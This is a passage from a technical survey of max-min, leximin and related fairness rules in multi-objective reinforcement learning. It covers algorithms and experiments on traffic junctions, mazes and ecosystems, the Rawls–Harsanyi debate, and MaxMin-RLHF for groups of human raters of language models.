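Michailidis and colleagues let the designer relax the test with a number λ between 0 and 1, which mixes the running totals with the sorted returns. At λ = 0 the result is the Lorenz front, and higher values also keep vectors that are more unequal. For example, (5, 4) eliminates (8, 0) when λ is at most 1/4, but not when λ is higher.

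Their agents use deterministic policies, which can weaken the guarantee. If an agent in the one-state example must repeat one action forever, the running totals are (0, 30), (0, 30) and (10, 20). None dominates another, so the "fair" set includes two policies that each score zero on one objective.

### A fixed order of priority

Leximin is easy to confuse with a fixed priority order because researchers call both lexicographic. Under a priority order, the designer ranks the objectives in advance. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to maximise the first reward, then to maximise the second among the policies that are best for the first, and so on. This makes sense when one objective is safety and another is speed, but it doesn't protect the worst-off objective. If the first objective has priority in the one-state example,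 the agent always plays a₁ and gets returns of (30, 0).

The two rules also treat chance differently. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) starts from Hausner's theorem that dropping only continuity from the standard axioms of rational choice leads to utilities ranked in a fixed order of priority. Continuity says that a small enough change in probabilities cannot make a drastic difference. A ranking with a fixed order of priority never prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes. Leximin can, because it ranks (15, 15), the average of a coin toss between (30, 0) and (0, 30), above either outcome, so it keeps max-min's time inconsistency.

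Under a strict priority order, the second objective matters only when policies tie exactly on the first, and learned estimates rarely tie. Skalse and colleagues therefore treat actions as equal if their estimated values are within a tolerance τ. The tolerance applies at every step, so with discount factor γ the first objective can lose up to τ/(1 − γ) in total, which is 10 for τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

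### The rules side by side

The table gives expected returns for γ = 0.9. The one-state example has the actions (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The third case is included because its max-min optimum is unique, so any other choice has a lower minimum.

| Rule | Actions (1, 1), (1, 2) | One-state example | Actions (2, 2), (1, 5) | Only breaks max-min ties? | Always one return vector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
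| Max-min | All from (10, 10) to (10, 20) | (15, 15) | (20, 20) | – | No |
| Leximin | (10, 20) | (15, 15) | (20, 20) | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum + 0.1 × sum | (10, 20) | (15, 15) | (20, 20) | Only if the multiple is small enough | No |
| Gini, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | (10, 20) | (15, 15) | (10, 50) | No | No |
| Nash welfare | (10, 20) | (15, 15) | (13.3, 40) | No | Yes, if all returns can be positive |
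| Soft minimum, c = 1 | (10, 20) | (15, 15) | (19.7, 20.8) | No, but the loss is at most (log K)/c | Yes |
| Lorenz dominance | (10, 20) | (15, 15) | All from (20, 20) to (10, 50) | No, it keeps a set | No |
| Priority to the first objective | (10, 20) | (30, 0) | (20, 20) | No | Yes |

The uniqueness column assumes that policies may randomise. None of the rules guarantees a unique policy, because they all depend only on expected returns. The policy is unique in the first case, where the only way to earn (10, 20) is to always take the second action. But in the one-state example, the two coin policies and the schedule that helps whichever objective is behind still tie under every rule in the table. A designer who needs a single policy can fix the return vector by leximin, then maximise entropy among the policies that attain it. This determines the action probabilities in every state the agent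 visits without lowering any expected return. If single runs matter, the better second step is to choose the policy with the highest expected minimum, which in the one-state example is the schedule.

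## How well do learning algorithms find max-min policies?

Linear programming can find a max-min or leximin policy exactly, but only when the problem is small and the designer knows its rewards and transition probabilities. An agent at a traffic junction has to learn from experience instead. Most of the algorithms in this section repeat three steps: train the agent for the current weights, find out how well it does on each objective, and shift weight towards the objectives on which it does badly. They differ mainly in how they do the second and third steps.

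### Twenty copies of a network

Park and colleagues look for the weights at which L(w), the highest weighted return the agent can earn, is lowest. They had no formula for the slope of L, so they estimated it by changing the weights slightly and observing how L changed. The estimates come from a *Q-network*, a neural network that predicts the value of each action in each state. After a short warm-up with equal weights, every round goes as follows:

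1. The agent acts in the environment and stores what happened.
2. The algorithm draws 20 weight vectors close to the current one, by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight.
3. It makes 20 copies of the Q-network and trains each copy for one step on its own weights, using the same batch of 32 stored experiences.
4. It computes an estimate of L from each copy and fits a linear formula to the 20 results. The fitted coefficients are the estimated slopes.
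5. It discards the copies, moves the weights a small step downhill, and corrects them so that they are non-negative and sum to one.
6. It trains the main network for three steps with the new weights.

Park and colleagues prove that, as the number of copies grows, the fitted slopes approach those of a slightly smoothed version of L, in which each value is an average over nearby weights. The proof assumes exact values of L. In practice, a copy that has trained for one step has barely adapted to its new weights, so its value is only a rough estimate of L. The copies are also unnecessary, because the slope for each weight is the agent's return on the corresponding objective, which later algorithms estimate directly.

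### A maze, a junction and an ecosystem

Park and colleagues compared their agent with one that maximised the average of the rewards and another that aimed to maximise the expected minimum, using a method adapted from Siddique, Weng and Zimmer. They first tested the agents in the four-room maze with one item of the first type and three of the second.

| Agent | Items of first type (at most 1) | Items of second type (at most 3) |
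|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 0.96 | 2.88 |
| Average reward | 0.76 | 2.56 |
| Expected minimum | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The max-min agent did best on both objectives. But a single policy can collect everything in this maze, so it is best for all three aims. The test therefore shows which method learned fastest, but gives little evidence about which aim is fairest.

The expected-minimum agent predicts its future return on each objective and takes the action whose lowest prediction is highest. Park and colleagues attribute its poor result to a slow start. If all predictions begin at zero, the lowest one stays at zero until the agent has learned about both types of item. A second problem is that the formula ignores past rewards. Once the agent has taken the only item of the first type, it can earn nothing more on that objective, so every action has a lowest future return of zero and the agent has no reason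 to fetch the other items. Peng and colleagues showed that an agent with this aim needs to remember what it has already earned.

The traffic junction is a better test because its roads compete for green lights. The lowest return was −1455 for the max-min agent, −1837 for the expected-minimum agent and −2397 for the average-reward agent. The max-min agent also came close to equal returns, as the equaliser rule predicts. Its standard deviation across the four roads was about 175, compared with 937 for the average-reward agent. When Park and colleagues kept the weights equal throughout training, the gap between the busy and quiet roads widened again, so the learned weights seem to explain the improvement. Using fewer than about 20 copies also widened the gap.

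The learned weights were 0.43 for the north road, 0.30 for the south, 0.15 for the east and 0.12 for the west. The same light phases serve the north and south roads, so the split between their weights probably means little. The combined weights, 0.73 for north and south and 0.27 for east and west, are more informative.

In a third task, the agent managed simulated populations of endangered sea otters and the abalone they eat. The max-min agent earned returns of 27 and 38 for the two species, the expected-minimum agent 22 and 29, and the average-reward agent 4 and 87. Park and colleagues had no exact solution to compare with, so it is hard to tell how close the max-min agent came to the optimum. Its returns would not be optimal if some undominated policy gave both species equal returns. The task also treats one unit of otters as equal to one unit of abalone, and Byeon and colleagues acknowledge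 that max-min works best when the objectives share a unit.

### Why weights and policies swing

In the one-state example, where the actions earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), gradient steps made the weights jump between (0.60, 0.40) and (0.45, 0.55), and every greedy policy earned reward on only one objective. This happened because the agent switched completely to another action after a small change in the weights, and the weights then moved too far in response to the new returns.

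An entropy bonus makes the agent respond less sharply to changes in the weights, but the weights can still overshoot. Suppose γ is 0.9, the bonus α is 0.1, the weights start at (0.6, 0.4), and the agent retrains fully after each weight change.

| Step size for the weights | Weight on the first objective | How often the agent plays a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ends up alternating between about 0.57 and 0.43 | About 99% in one round and 1% in the next |
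| 0.001 | Within 0.0001 of 1/2 after 20 rounds | Almost exactly as often as a₂ |

In this example, the weights settle only if the step size is below about 0.0044. This limit is proportional to α, so an agent with a smaller bonus has to learn its weights more slowly.

The row with the larger step size shows why it matters whether the last policy converges or only the average does. Over many rounds, the agent plays a₁ and a₂ about equally often, so the average of its policies is close to optimal. But a designer normally saves the network from the last round, and that network almost completely neglects one objective. If the last iterate converges, the saved network approaches the solution, so the designer doesn't have to worry about stopping at a bad moment.

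Averaging over episodes can also hide swings. Park and colleagues scored their junction agent on its 32 most recent episodes, about the last tenth of training. If the agent had favoured one pair of roads early in that period and the other pair later, the averaged returns would still have looked balanced. This possibility is worth taking seriously because when Byeon and colleagues ran the 2024 method on small random problems with two states, its value kept oscillating in the three cases they plot.

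Siddique, Weng and Zimmer proposed another learner, whose weights change even more abruptly. In its max-min form, it finds the objective with the lowest return in the latest batch of experience and trains only on that one until the next batch. Its policy still changes gradually because it uses *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far one update can change the agent's behaviour. If each update moved the probability of a₁ by 0.1 in the one-state example, that probability could end up alternating between 0.45 and 0.55. The lowest return would then be 13.5 instead of 15, which is much better than 0.

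### Updating the weights with a formula

Byeon and colleagues' algorithm, ERAM, makes both players move gradually. In every round, the learner improves its policy a little for the current weights, using PPO in large problems. The adversary then computes new weights in a single step:

new wₖ ∝ (old wₖ)^b · exp( −(1 − b)·Jₖ(π)/τ ).

The number b, between 0 and 1, sets how much the old weights count, and τ is the size of the adversary's bonus for spreading its weights. Suppose the weights are (0.5, 0.5), the returns are (20, 10), b is 0.5 and τ is 10. One update changes the weights to (0.38, 0.62). If the returns stayed the same, repeated updates would make the weights converge to (0.27, 0.73). With a very small τ, they would converge to a point close to (0, 1).

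Because of this bonus, ERAM's target is the soft minimum with c = 1/τ rather than the exact lowest return, if we ignore the learner's own entropy bonus. The resulting policy's lowest return can therefore fall short of the max-min value by up to τ·log K.

Byeon and colleagues prove that, in finite problems, the last policy and the last weights converge to the solution of this regularised game. Each round reduces the error by at least a fixed proportion. The policy has to learn faster than the weights. In their small test problems, the step size was 0.01 for the policy and 0.0001 for the weights.

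The theorem has a condition that makes it much less useful than it sounds. It requires τ to be at least

12K·(r_max + α·log|A|)² / (α(1 − γ)⁴),

where r_max is the largest reward and α is the learner's entropy coefficient. In their smallest test problems, with two objectives, two actions, rewards of up to 20, γ = 0.95 and α = 0.05, this comes to about 30 billion. Byeon and colleagues used τ = 0.05. No return in those problems exceeds 400, so with a τ of 30 billion the adversary would keep the weights equal to several decimal places, and the learner would simply maximise the average. They also show that the regularised solution is close to the max-min solution when α and τ are small, but the theorem does not cover small values of τ.

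The case for ERAM therefore depends on experiments. Byeon and colleagues ran it on random problems of three sizes, 50 of each, with up to four states and six objectives, and measured the Nash gap, which is zero only at an exact solution. The gap fell quickly for all three sizes, even though τ was far too small for the theorem to apply.

They also propose a variant called ARAM, whose bonus pulls the weights towards a reference that it recalculates in every round, rather than towards equality as ERAM's does. ARAM multiplies each objective's reward by the reward of the currently worst objective, averages the product over recent experience, and uses a softmax to turn these averages into the reference weights. At the junction, where all rewards are negative, the product is largest for roads that have long queues at the same time as the worst road, so those roads get more weight.

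With positive rewards, the same formula can favour an objective that is already ahead. Suppose an agent always takes the second of two actions worth (1, 1) and (1, 2). The products are 1 and 2, which gives reference weights of 0.27 and 0.73. These weights happen to help here, because they break the tie in favour of (10, 20). If the objectives conflicted, such weights would pull the agent away from the worst-off one. Byeon and colleagues do not prove that ARAM converges.

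### Results at the junction

Byeon and colleagues tested six methods on three versions of the traffic task. In the first, one pair of roads has four times as much traffic as the other, as in the 2024 task. In the second, the west and north roads are busy and the other two are quiet. The third has the same traffic as the second, but each of the 16 lanes is an objective. The table gives the lowest return in each run, averaged over five runs.

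| Method | Four roads | Four roads, different traffic | Sixteen lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | −1160 | −2696 | −15,043 |
| ERAM | −1387 | −2732 | −17,334 |
| 2024 method | −1681 | −3510 | −23,663 |
| Currently worst objective | −1731 | −3501 | −21,663 |
| Expected minimum | −1838 | −3053 | −17,792 |
| Average reward | −2774 | −4245 | −27,499 |

Every method that takes the worst-off objective into account beat the average-reward agent. Among these methods, how well a method learns seems to matter more than what it is designed to optimize. The expected-minimum agent optimizes the wrong quantity, because it is scored here on the minimum of the expected returns, but it still did better than the 2024 method on both harder versions.

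ARAM's lead over ERAM on the second version is only about 1%, and Byeon and colleagues do not report how much the scores varied between runs. They also tuned the two new methods separately for each version, choosing among 63 combinations of the settings that control the weights. This tuning matters particularly for ERAM, whose results became much worse when b was close to zero. With the worst settings on the first version, ERAM's lowest return was near −6000, about twice as bad as the average-reward agent's, while ARAM stayed between roughly −1300 and −1700.

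On three other tasks, ARAM also had the highest score:

| Method | Otters and abalone | Robot arm with four targets | Larger maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | 31 | 25.27 | 1.80 |
| ERAM | 27 | 25.13 | 1.56 |
| 2024 method | 27 | 23.54 | 1.02 |
| Currently worst objective | 27 | 24.32 | 1.47 |
| Expected minimum | 22 | 23.90 | 0.02 |
| Average reward | 4 | 22.44 | 0.12 |

The larger maze has two items of the first type, so its scores cannot be compared with the 0.96 from 2024. The 2024 method collected about half of what was available there. In the robot-arm task, where the reward for each target depends on how close the arm's tip is to it, all six methods scored within about 12% of each other.

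The new methods also need less computation. ERAM trained in 111 minutes on the first junction, against 346 for the 2024 method, and used 13,704 network parameters in each weight update instead of 274,084. It uses fewer parameters because it drops the copies, but most of the time saving is more likely to come from using PPO instead of the 2024 method's Q-learning. When Park and colleagues timed their own method at the junction, learning the weights with 20 copies added only about 8% to the running time. The learner that trains on the currently worst objective also uses PPO, and it took 122 minutes.

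### Adding limits on power, energy and emissions

Park and colleagues (2026) extend the method to agents that must also stay within limits, such as a cap on emissions. Each limit has a multiplier, which adds a penalty to the weighted reward. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls towards zero while the agent stays within it. Unlike the weights, the multipliers don't have to sum to one. In large problems, another network predicts the agent's return on each objective and the quantity each limit restricts, and the algorithm uses these predictions to update the weights and multipliers together.

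For finite problems, Park and colleagues (2026) prove that the last weights and multipliers converge, up to an error that depends on how accurate the action values are. When the actions' return vectors don't vary enough for that proof, their fallback theorem covers only the average of the weights over training. This guarantee is still more useful than one about the average policy, because averaging a few numbers is easy and, with an entropy bonus, each weight vector has exactly one best policy. A designer could average the weights and then train an agent for that average.

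On the small random problems with known solutions, the method's error was as low as 0.004. An agent without the limits had an error of 0.325, and one with the limits but equal weights had an error of 0.657. Those two agents were solving different problems, so their larger errors are weak evidence about the method.

Three larger simulations followed. In the first, the agent heats and cools a building with 23 zones, and the objectives are comfort on the bottom, middle and top floors. In the second, a four-legged robot must move fast in two directions, one of which has more friction. The third is the 16-lane junction with a limit on carbon dioxide. Each cell gives the cost first and the lowest return second, averaged over five runs.

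| Method | Building (power limit 180) | Robot (energy limit 50) | Junction (CO₂ limit 70,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min with limit | 178.7; 639.8 | 28.3; 92.2 | 69,147; −25,229 |
| Average reward with limit | 171.4; 620.9 | 47.8; 83.0 | 67,887; −27,830 |
| Average reward, no limit | 203.7; 641.5 | 275.3; 98.8 | 77,757; −20,434 |
| 2024 method, no limit | 202.1; 653.6 | 111.7; 92.7 | 73,162; −21,527 |
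| ARAM, no limit | 276.9; 664.3 | 620.7; 101.3 | 88,748; −19,700 |
| Random actions | 227.8; 433.9 | 146.5; 48.2 | 82,698; −27,523 |

Only the first two methods stayed within the limits. Of those two, the max-min agent's lowest return was better than the other's by 3% in the building, 11% for the robot and 9% at the junction. In the building, Park and colleagues (2026) also ran their method with the weights fixed at one third each. The lowest return fell from 639.8 to 626.7 with almost the same power use, so learning the weights helps slightly.

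The junction results are less encouraging, as the max-min agent's worst lane did only 8% better than under random lights. Among the methods without a limit, the average-reward agent served its worst lane better than the 2024 max-min method did. Sixteen objectives seem hard for these algorithms, and Park and colleagues (2026) point out that most standard test problems have fewer than four.

The robot agent trained with an energy limit of 50 units probably didn't find the best policy for that limit. It used only 28.3 units, and in theory a limit that isn't reached has a multiplier of zero and doesn't affect the solution. The agent should therefore have done at least as well as ARAM, which had no limit and reached 101.3. When Park and colleagues (2026) tightened the limit to 40, the agent used more energy, 36.5 units, and its lowest return rose slightly to 92.9. Park and colleagues note that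 experimenting with real equipment to find a suitable limit can itself be risky.

### Learning from records

All these agents learn by trying things out. A hospital, for example, can't let an agent experiment on patients, but it may have plenty of records of past treatments. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent from a fixed set of recorded runs. It maximises a sum of concave functions of the expected returns, minus a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. The penalty is there because the agent can't reliably estimate the results of actions that rarely appear in the data.

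The setting ρ, which Kim and colleagues write as α, controls how much the worst-off objective counts. Each objective gets an implicit weight of 1/Jₖ^ρ, which the algorithm learns along with the policy. If the returns are 10 and 20, the lower one has twice the weight of the higher when ρ is 1, and 1,024 times the weight when ρ is 10. The rule is the plain sum at ρ = 0 and Nash welfare at ρ = 1, and it approaches max-min as ρ grows but never reaches it. Like Nash welfare, it needs positive returns.

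Kim and colleagues show that the recovery failure occurs here too without the penalty. With the penalty, the weighted sum and the fair rule have the same unique solution. The recorded behaviour is a kind of reference policy, so if the records come from doctors who neglected some patients, the agent will tend to neglect them too.

In one test, agents learned from 300 recorded runs of random movement in a maze with three goals, each a separate objective. The agent that maximised the sum of the returns favoured the nearest goal and got a total return of 0.086. The agent that maximised Nash welfare visited the goals about equally and got a total of 0.082. Jain's fairness index, which is 1 when all returns are equal and 1/3 when one of three objectives gets everything, was 0.50 for the first agent and 0.996 for the second. The loss in total return was small in this maze, but it would presumably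 be larger if one goal were much farther away than the others.

### One network for many degrees of fairness

A designer may not know in advance how strongly to favour the worst-off. Siddique and colleagues therefore train one network for a range of Gini rules, giving it the weights on the sorted returns as an input. During training, the algorithm samples many weight vectors and applies the Gini rule for each, so a user can choose one afterwards without retraining.

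Siddique and colleagues prove that the fair policies they want always belong to the *convex coverage set*, the set of policies that each maximise some weighted sum of the returns. An existing method for learning this set may still not be enough to find them. In the one-state example, a method that keeps one deterministic policy for each weight vector would never keep the fair coin, although the coin belongs to the set.

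Their three algorithms deal with this to different degrees. The first learns policies that depend only on the current state. The second adds the rewards earned so far to the state, so the agent can favour an objective that has fallen behind. The third learns randomised policies. Siddique and colleagues report fairer results than earlier methods gave in three test domains.

### Do repeated runs agree?

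Most of these experiments report only the lowest return. Byeon and colleagues show a little more by scoring the same junction agents with two measures. Their own measure takes the lowest return in each run and then averages these over the five runs. The measure used in 2024 averages each road's return over the runs and then takes the lowest average.

The two scores are equal only if the same road is worst off in every run. Otherwise, averaging each road's results across runs before finding the worst hides some of the neglect. On the first junction, the 2024 method scores −1681 by the newer measure and −1455 by the older one, so the worst-off road was not the same in every run. The table gives the difference between the two scores for each method.

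| Method | Four roads | Four roads, different traffic | Sixteen lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | 20 | 107 | 644 |
| ERAM | 0 | 164 | 2,075 |
| 2024 method | 226 | 0 | 5,909 |
| Currently worst objective | 128 | 407 | 2,094 |
| Expected minimum | 0 | 383 | 1,315 |
| Average reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average-reward agent neglected the same road or lane in every run. With sixteen lanes, the worst-off lane varied between runs for every other method. Ties, near-ties or incomplete training could explain this, but the published scores don't show which. Even where the difference is zero, the runs may differ on the other roads.

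Byeon and colleagues argue that the older measure misrepresents the individual agents because it averages the returns of different policies. They are right if the designer will install only one agent, but the older score does describe a policy the designer could use, which is to pick one of the five agents at random at the start of each episode. With sixteen lanes, this would raise the 2024 method's lowest expected return from −23,663, the average for a single agent, to −17,754 without further training. Doing the same with ERAM would raise its lowest expected return from −17,334 to −15,259. Within any one episode, though, the drivers in some lane would wait as long as before.

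## Should the worst-off decide, and what happened when language models were trained that way?

Shortening waits in the worst lane usually lengthens them in other lanes, and an algorithm cannot determine whether that trade-off is fair. Rawls and Harsanyi debated the same kind of trade-off between citizens in the 1970s. In 2024, researchers began applying the max-min rule to language models, treating each group of human raters as an objective.

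### Rawls's case for the worst-off

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks which basic institutions people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, wealth or talents. He assumes they care only about their own prospects and those of their descendants. He argues that they would accept the *difference principle*, which judges a society by the position of its least advantaged members. If two societies are equally good for the worst-off, he compares the second-worst-off, and so on, which is the leximin rule.

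Rawls gives several reasons for such caution. The people behind the veil have no evidence about how likely they are to end up in any position. They care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and other principles might put them in a position they could not accept. A cautious choice would also be easier to defend to their descendants. Rawls adds a moral argument from Kant, who held that people should treat one another as ends and not only as means. In Rawls's view, a society that sacrifices one person's interests because others gain more treats that person as a means.

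### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, accepts the veil of ignorance but thinks rational people behind it would choose differently. He describes a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so someone who judges each option by its worst outcome must refuse it, however unlikely a crash is, and for the same reason could never cross a street.

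This example does not count against the max-min rule in reinforcement learning, which averages over chance events before taking the minimum. A one-in-a-million crash would barely change an expected return. Harsanyi's examples about people are harder to answer. In one, a doctor has a single dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months of life from the drug. Harsanyi says the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate, although it would do the other patient far more good.

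Suppose the drug would give A another 40 years and B another three months. If only this extra life counts and the doctor may hold a lottery, three of the rules discussed earlier lead to very different lotteries.

| Rule | Chance that A gets the drug | Extra life A can expect | Extra life B can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 40 years | None |
| Nash welfare (the product) | 50% | 20 years | 6 weeks |
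| Max-min | 0.6% | 3 months | 3 months |

Compared with the first row, A loses almost 40 years under the max-min lottery and B gains three months. If the doctor cannot hold a lottery, the two choices tie under max-min, because one patient gets no extra life either way. Leximin breaks the tie by giving the drug to A. Harsanyi's verdict therefore depends on counting B's cancer as part of B's position, rather than counting only what the drug does.

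Harsanyi also objects that people who follow the maximin rule act as if the worst position were certain, or nearly so, whatever they believe about the probabilities. For example, someone behind the veil would find the max-min lottery best only if they put the probability of being B at 99.4%, the weight the adversary gives to B. Harsanyi thinks they should assume an equal chance of being each person, which expresses the moral idea that everyone's interests count equally. A person who then maximises expected utility will choose the society with the highest average utility.

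He also rejects the argument from Kant. Denying B a drug that B does not own does not use B's body or property for other people's benefit. And if it did treat B as a means, letting A die for the sake of B's three months would treat A as a means even more.

### What Rawls answered

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, separates a criterion for fair distribution from a rule for choice under uncertainty, and calls them "two very different things". He says his reasons for the criterion do not depend on the rule. If so, the story about the plane is irrelevant. The distinction also counts against *The Harsanyi-Rawls debate*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, which presents the dispute as a choice between two ways of coping with uncertainty.

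Rawls replied to the medical example that his criterion applies to the institutions of a society, not to small-scale decisions such as how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept" because a national health service faces the same choice between the patients who would benefit most and those who are most hopelessly ill. He asked how many people must be involved before the moral principles change.

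Harsanyi is right that numbers alone cannot matter, but Rawls has a better reason for restricting the difference principle to basic institutions. These institutions shape people's whole lives, and nobody can opt out of them. A driver who waits a long time at one junction may be well off in every other way. This reason protects Rawls's theory from the example, but it also makes the theory a weak argument for max-min traffic lights. Rawls also makes an exception for saving between generations. The difference principle would forbid a poor generation to save for a richer one, because saving would make the worst-off worse off.

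Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that neither Rawls nor Harsanyi made a technical mistake. In his account, Rawls's veil represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. The two rules often agree in practice. Harsanyi accepts max-min as an approximation for problems such as setting income tax rates, because it needs less detailed comparisons between people. If a max-min study recommends a top tax rate of 50%, he would conclude that the best rate is probably a little lower. The approximation fails when two policies are nearly tied on the worst-off return, because the max-min rule can then halve one return for a tiny gain in the other.

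### When the objectives are not people

Neither moral argument applies directly to engineering quantities. It isn't unfair for a robot to move faster in one direction than in another. An engineer may still have a practical reason to maximise the minimum, as in cloud computing.

The objectives may also be several guesses about the one reward the designer wants. This is choice under uncertainty, and Harsanyi's objection applies fully because the designer usually has some evidence about which guess is right. In the one-state example, with actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), suppose the designer is 99% sure that the first reward is the right one. The fair coin guarantees a return of 15 whichever reward is right. Always playing a₁ has an expected return of 29.7, but it earns nothing if the designer is wrong.

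The guarantee is worth the sacrifice if a return of zero would be a disaster. Maximising the minimum can also protect against an agent that exploits errors in a learned reward, since behaviour that one reward model wrongly scores highly may still score badly on another. But an absurd guess about the reward that no policy can satisfy would always have the lowest score, and the designer has an obligation to a badly served person that doesn't extend to a guess.

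### One reward model for each group of raters

Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a second program, the *reward model*, learns to give each response a score r that predicts their choices. In the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

exp(r(y₁)) / [ exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)) ].

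The language model then learns to write responses that score highly without moving too far from the starting model.

A single reward model blends the preferences of everyone who supplied data. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed learning a separate reward model for each group u of raters and then solving

max over π of [ min over u of E[ r_u(x,y) ] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) ],

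where x is a prompt, y is the response and π_ref is the starting model. This is the max-min problem with the Kullback–Leibler penalty discussed earlier. *MPO* (2025) describes the method as one of two common approaches to diverse preferences, the other being a weighted sum.

If the raters' groups are unknown, the algorithm starts with a fixed number of reward models and assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The final training uses PPO and, like the method of Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, maximizes reward only for the group that is currently worst off.

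Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a model trained on the blended reward does worse for a given group than the best model for that group, and that the gap is larger if the group is smaller or its preferences are more distinctive. They call this an impossibility result. The gap is a real drawback of blending, but the result does not show that max-min avoids it, because no single model can be the best one for two groups that want different responses to the same prompt.

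### What the 2024 experiments found

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the comparisons favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. Each group was nearly indifferent to what the other wanted, so one policy could satisfy both objectives, as in the four-room maze.

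For the second experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and used GPT-4 as the raters. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the other, a single reward model predicted the larger group's choices 72% of the time and the smaller group's only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. Group A's percentage comes first, and A is the larger group wherever the sizes differ.

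| Training | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5; 60.0 | 54.5; 56.0 | 57.8; 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0; 52.0 | 53.7; 54.0 | 55.9; 52.6 |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1; 45.1 | 54.0; 46.0 | 56.0; 45.0 |

Max-min training raised the minority's figure by 10 to 15 points compared with the last row, and the majority lost nothing. The row for equal groups is a fairer comparison, because the reward models for max-min training came from equal numbers of raters in each group. Compared with that row, the second group gained only 2 to 8 points. With 50 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

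### What happens when the group is small

Because the max-min models in that experiment learned from balanced data, it did not show how the method works when the worst-off group is also small. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) studies that case. When a reward model learns only from its own group's comparisons, its error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. A group with a hundredth as much data as another can therefore expect an error about ten times as large.

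Their remedy is to have all the reward models use the same small set of learned traits, with each group giving those traits its own weights. If everyone likes correct answers, for example, the majority's data help the program recognise correctness for the minority too.

In one test, the majority wanted short film reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were short but above all positive. In the other, a model solved school maths problems for a majority that wanted brief answers and a minority that wanted long, step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score, on a different scale for each test.

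| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate reward models | Reviews, shared traits | Maths, separate reward models | Maths, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training with the minority's true reward scored 0.808 on the reviews and 0.415 on the maths problems, so poor reward estimates lowered the minority's scores considerably in both tests. Sharing traits helped throughout the review test, but in the maths test it helped only when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less. Group size cannot fully explain the results, since separate reward models did better when the minority supplied 1% of the maths data than when it supplied 5%. These main results cover only the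 minority's scores, so they do not show how much the majority lost.

Mukherjee and colleagues also prove a bound under which every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows. The bound cannot hold as stated for a very small group, because the traits can be learned from everyone's data, but how much a group cares about each trait can be learned only from that group's own comparisons.

### Are the groups' rewards on a common scale?

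The max-min rule can compare the groups' rewards only if they share a zero and a unit, just as with waiting time and fuel, and comparison data don't determine either one. For example, adding 5 to all of a group's rewards leaves every probability in the Bradley–Terry formula unchanged, because the formula depends only on the differences between the responses' rewards.

Suppose a model can give response A or response B to a prompt. The first group prefers A in 88% of its comparisons, and the second group prefers B in 62%. The formula turns these figures into reward gaps of about 2 and 0.5. Without the penalty for leaving the starting model, the max-min answer depends entirely on where we set the zero point of each group's reward.

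| Response with a reward of zero | How often the model should give A |
|---|---|
| The one the group likes less | 20% |
| An imaginary one halfway between the two | 50% |
| The one the group likes more | 80% |

All three rows fit the raters' choices equally well. The algorithm by Chakraborty and colleagues compares the learned rewards directly, so a constant that has no effect on the fit may determine which group it treats as worst-off. Mukherjee and colleagues state a lemma that would avoid this problem. Each group's reward defines an ideal model, and they claim that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal model is the most random. The lemma cannot be true in general, because adding a constant to one group's reward can change which group has the lowest reward without changing any group's ideal model.

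The unit used to measure reward is also a problem. With the first choice of zero, the group with the clearer preference gets its favourite response only 20% of the time, because its larger reward gap makes it look better off. The size of a reward gap also reflects how consistently people choose and how much the group's members agree, as well as how strongly they feel.

Other rules need less information. A sum does not depend on the zeros, and with equal weights it gives A in the example. Nash welfare does not depend on the units, and it gives each response half the time if each group's zero is at the response it likes less. Harsanyi admits that utilitarians also have to compare people's utilities and will often get it wrong. He suggests imagining oneself in another person's circumstances with that person's tastes, and points out that people already do this when they choose presents or decide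 which friend needs help most.

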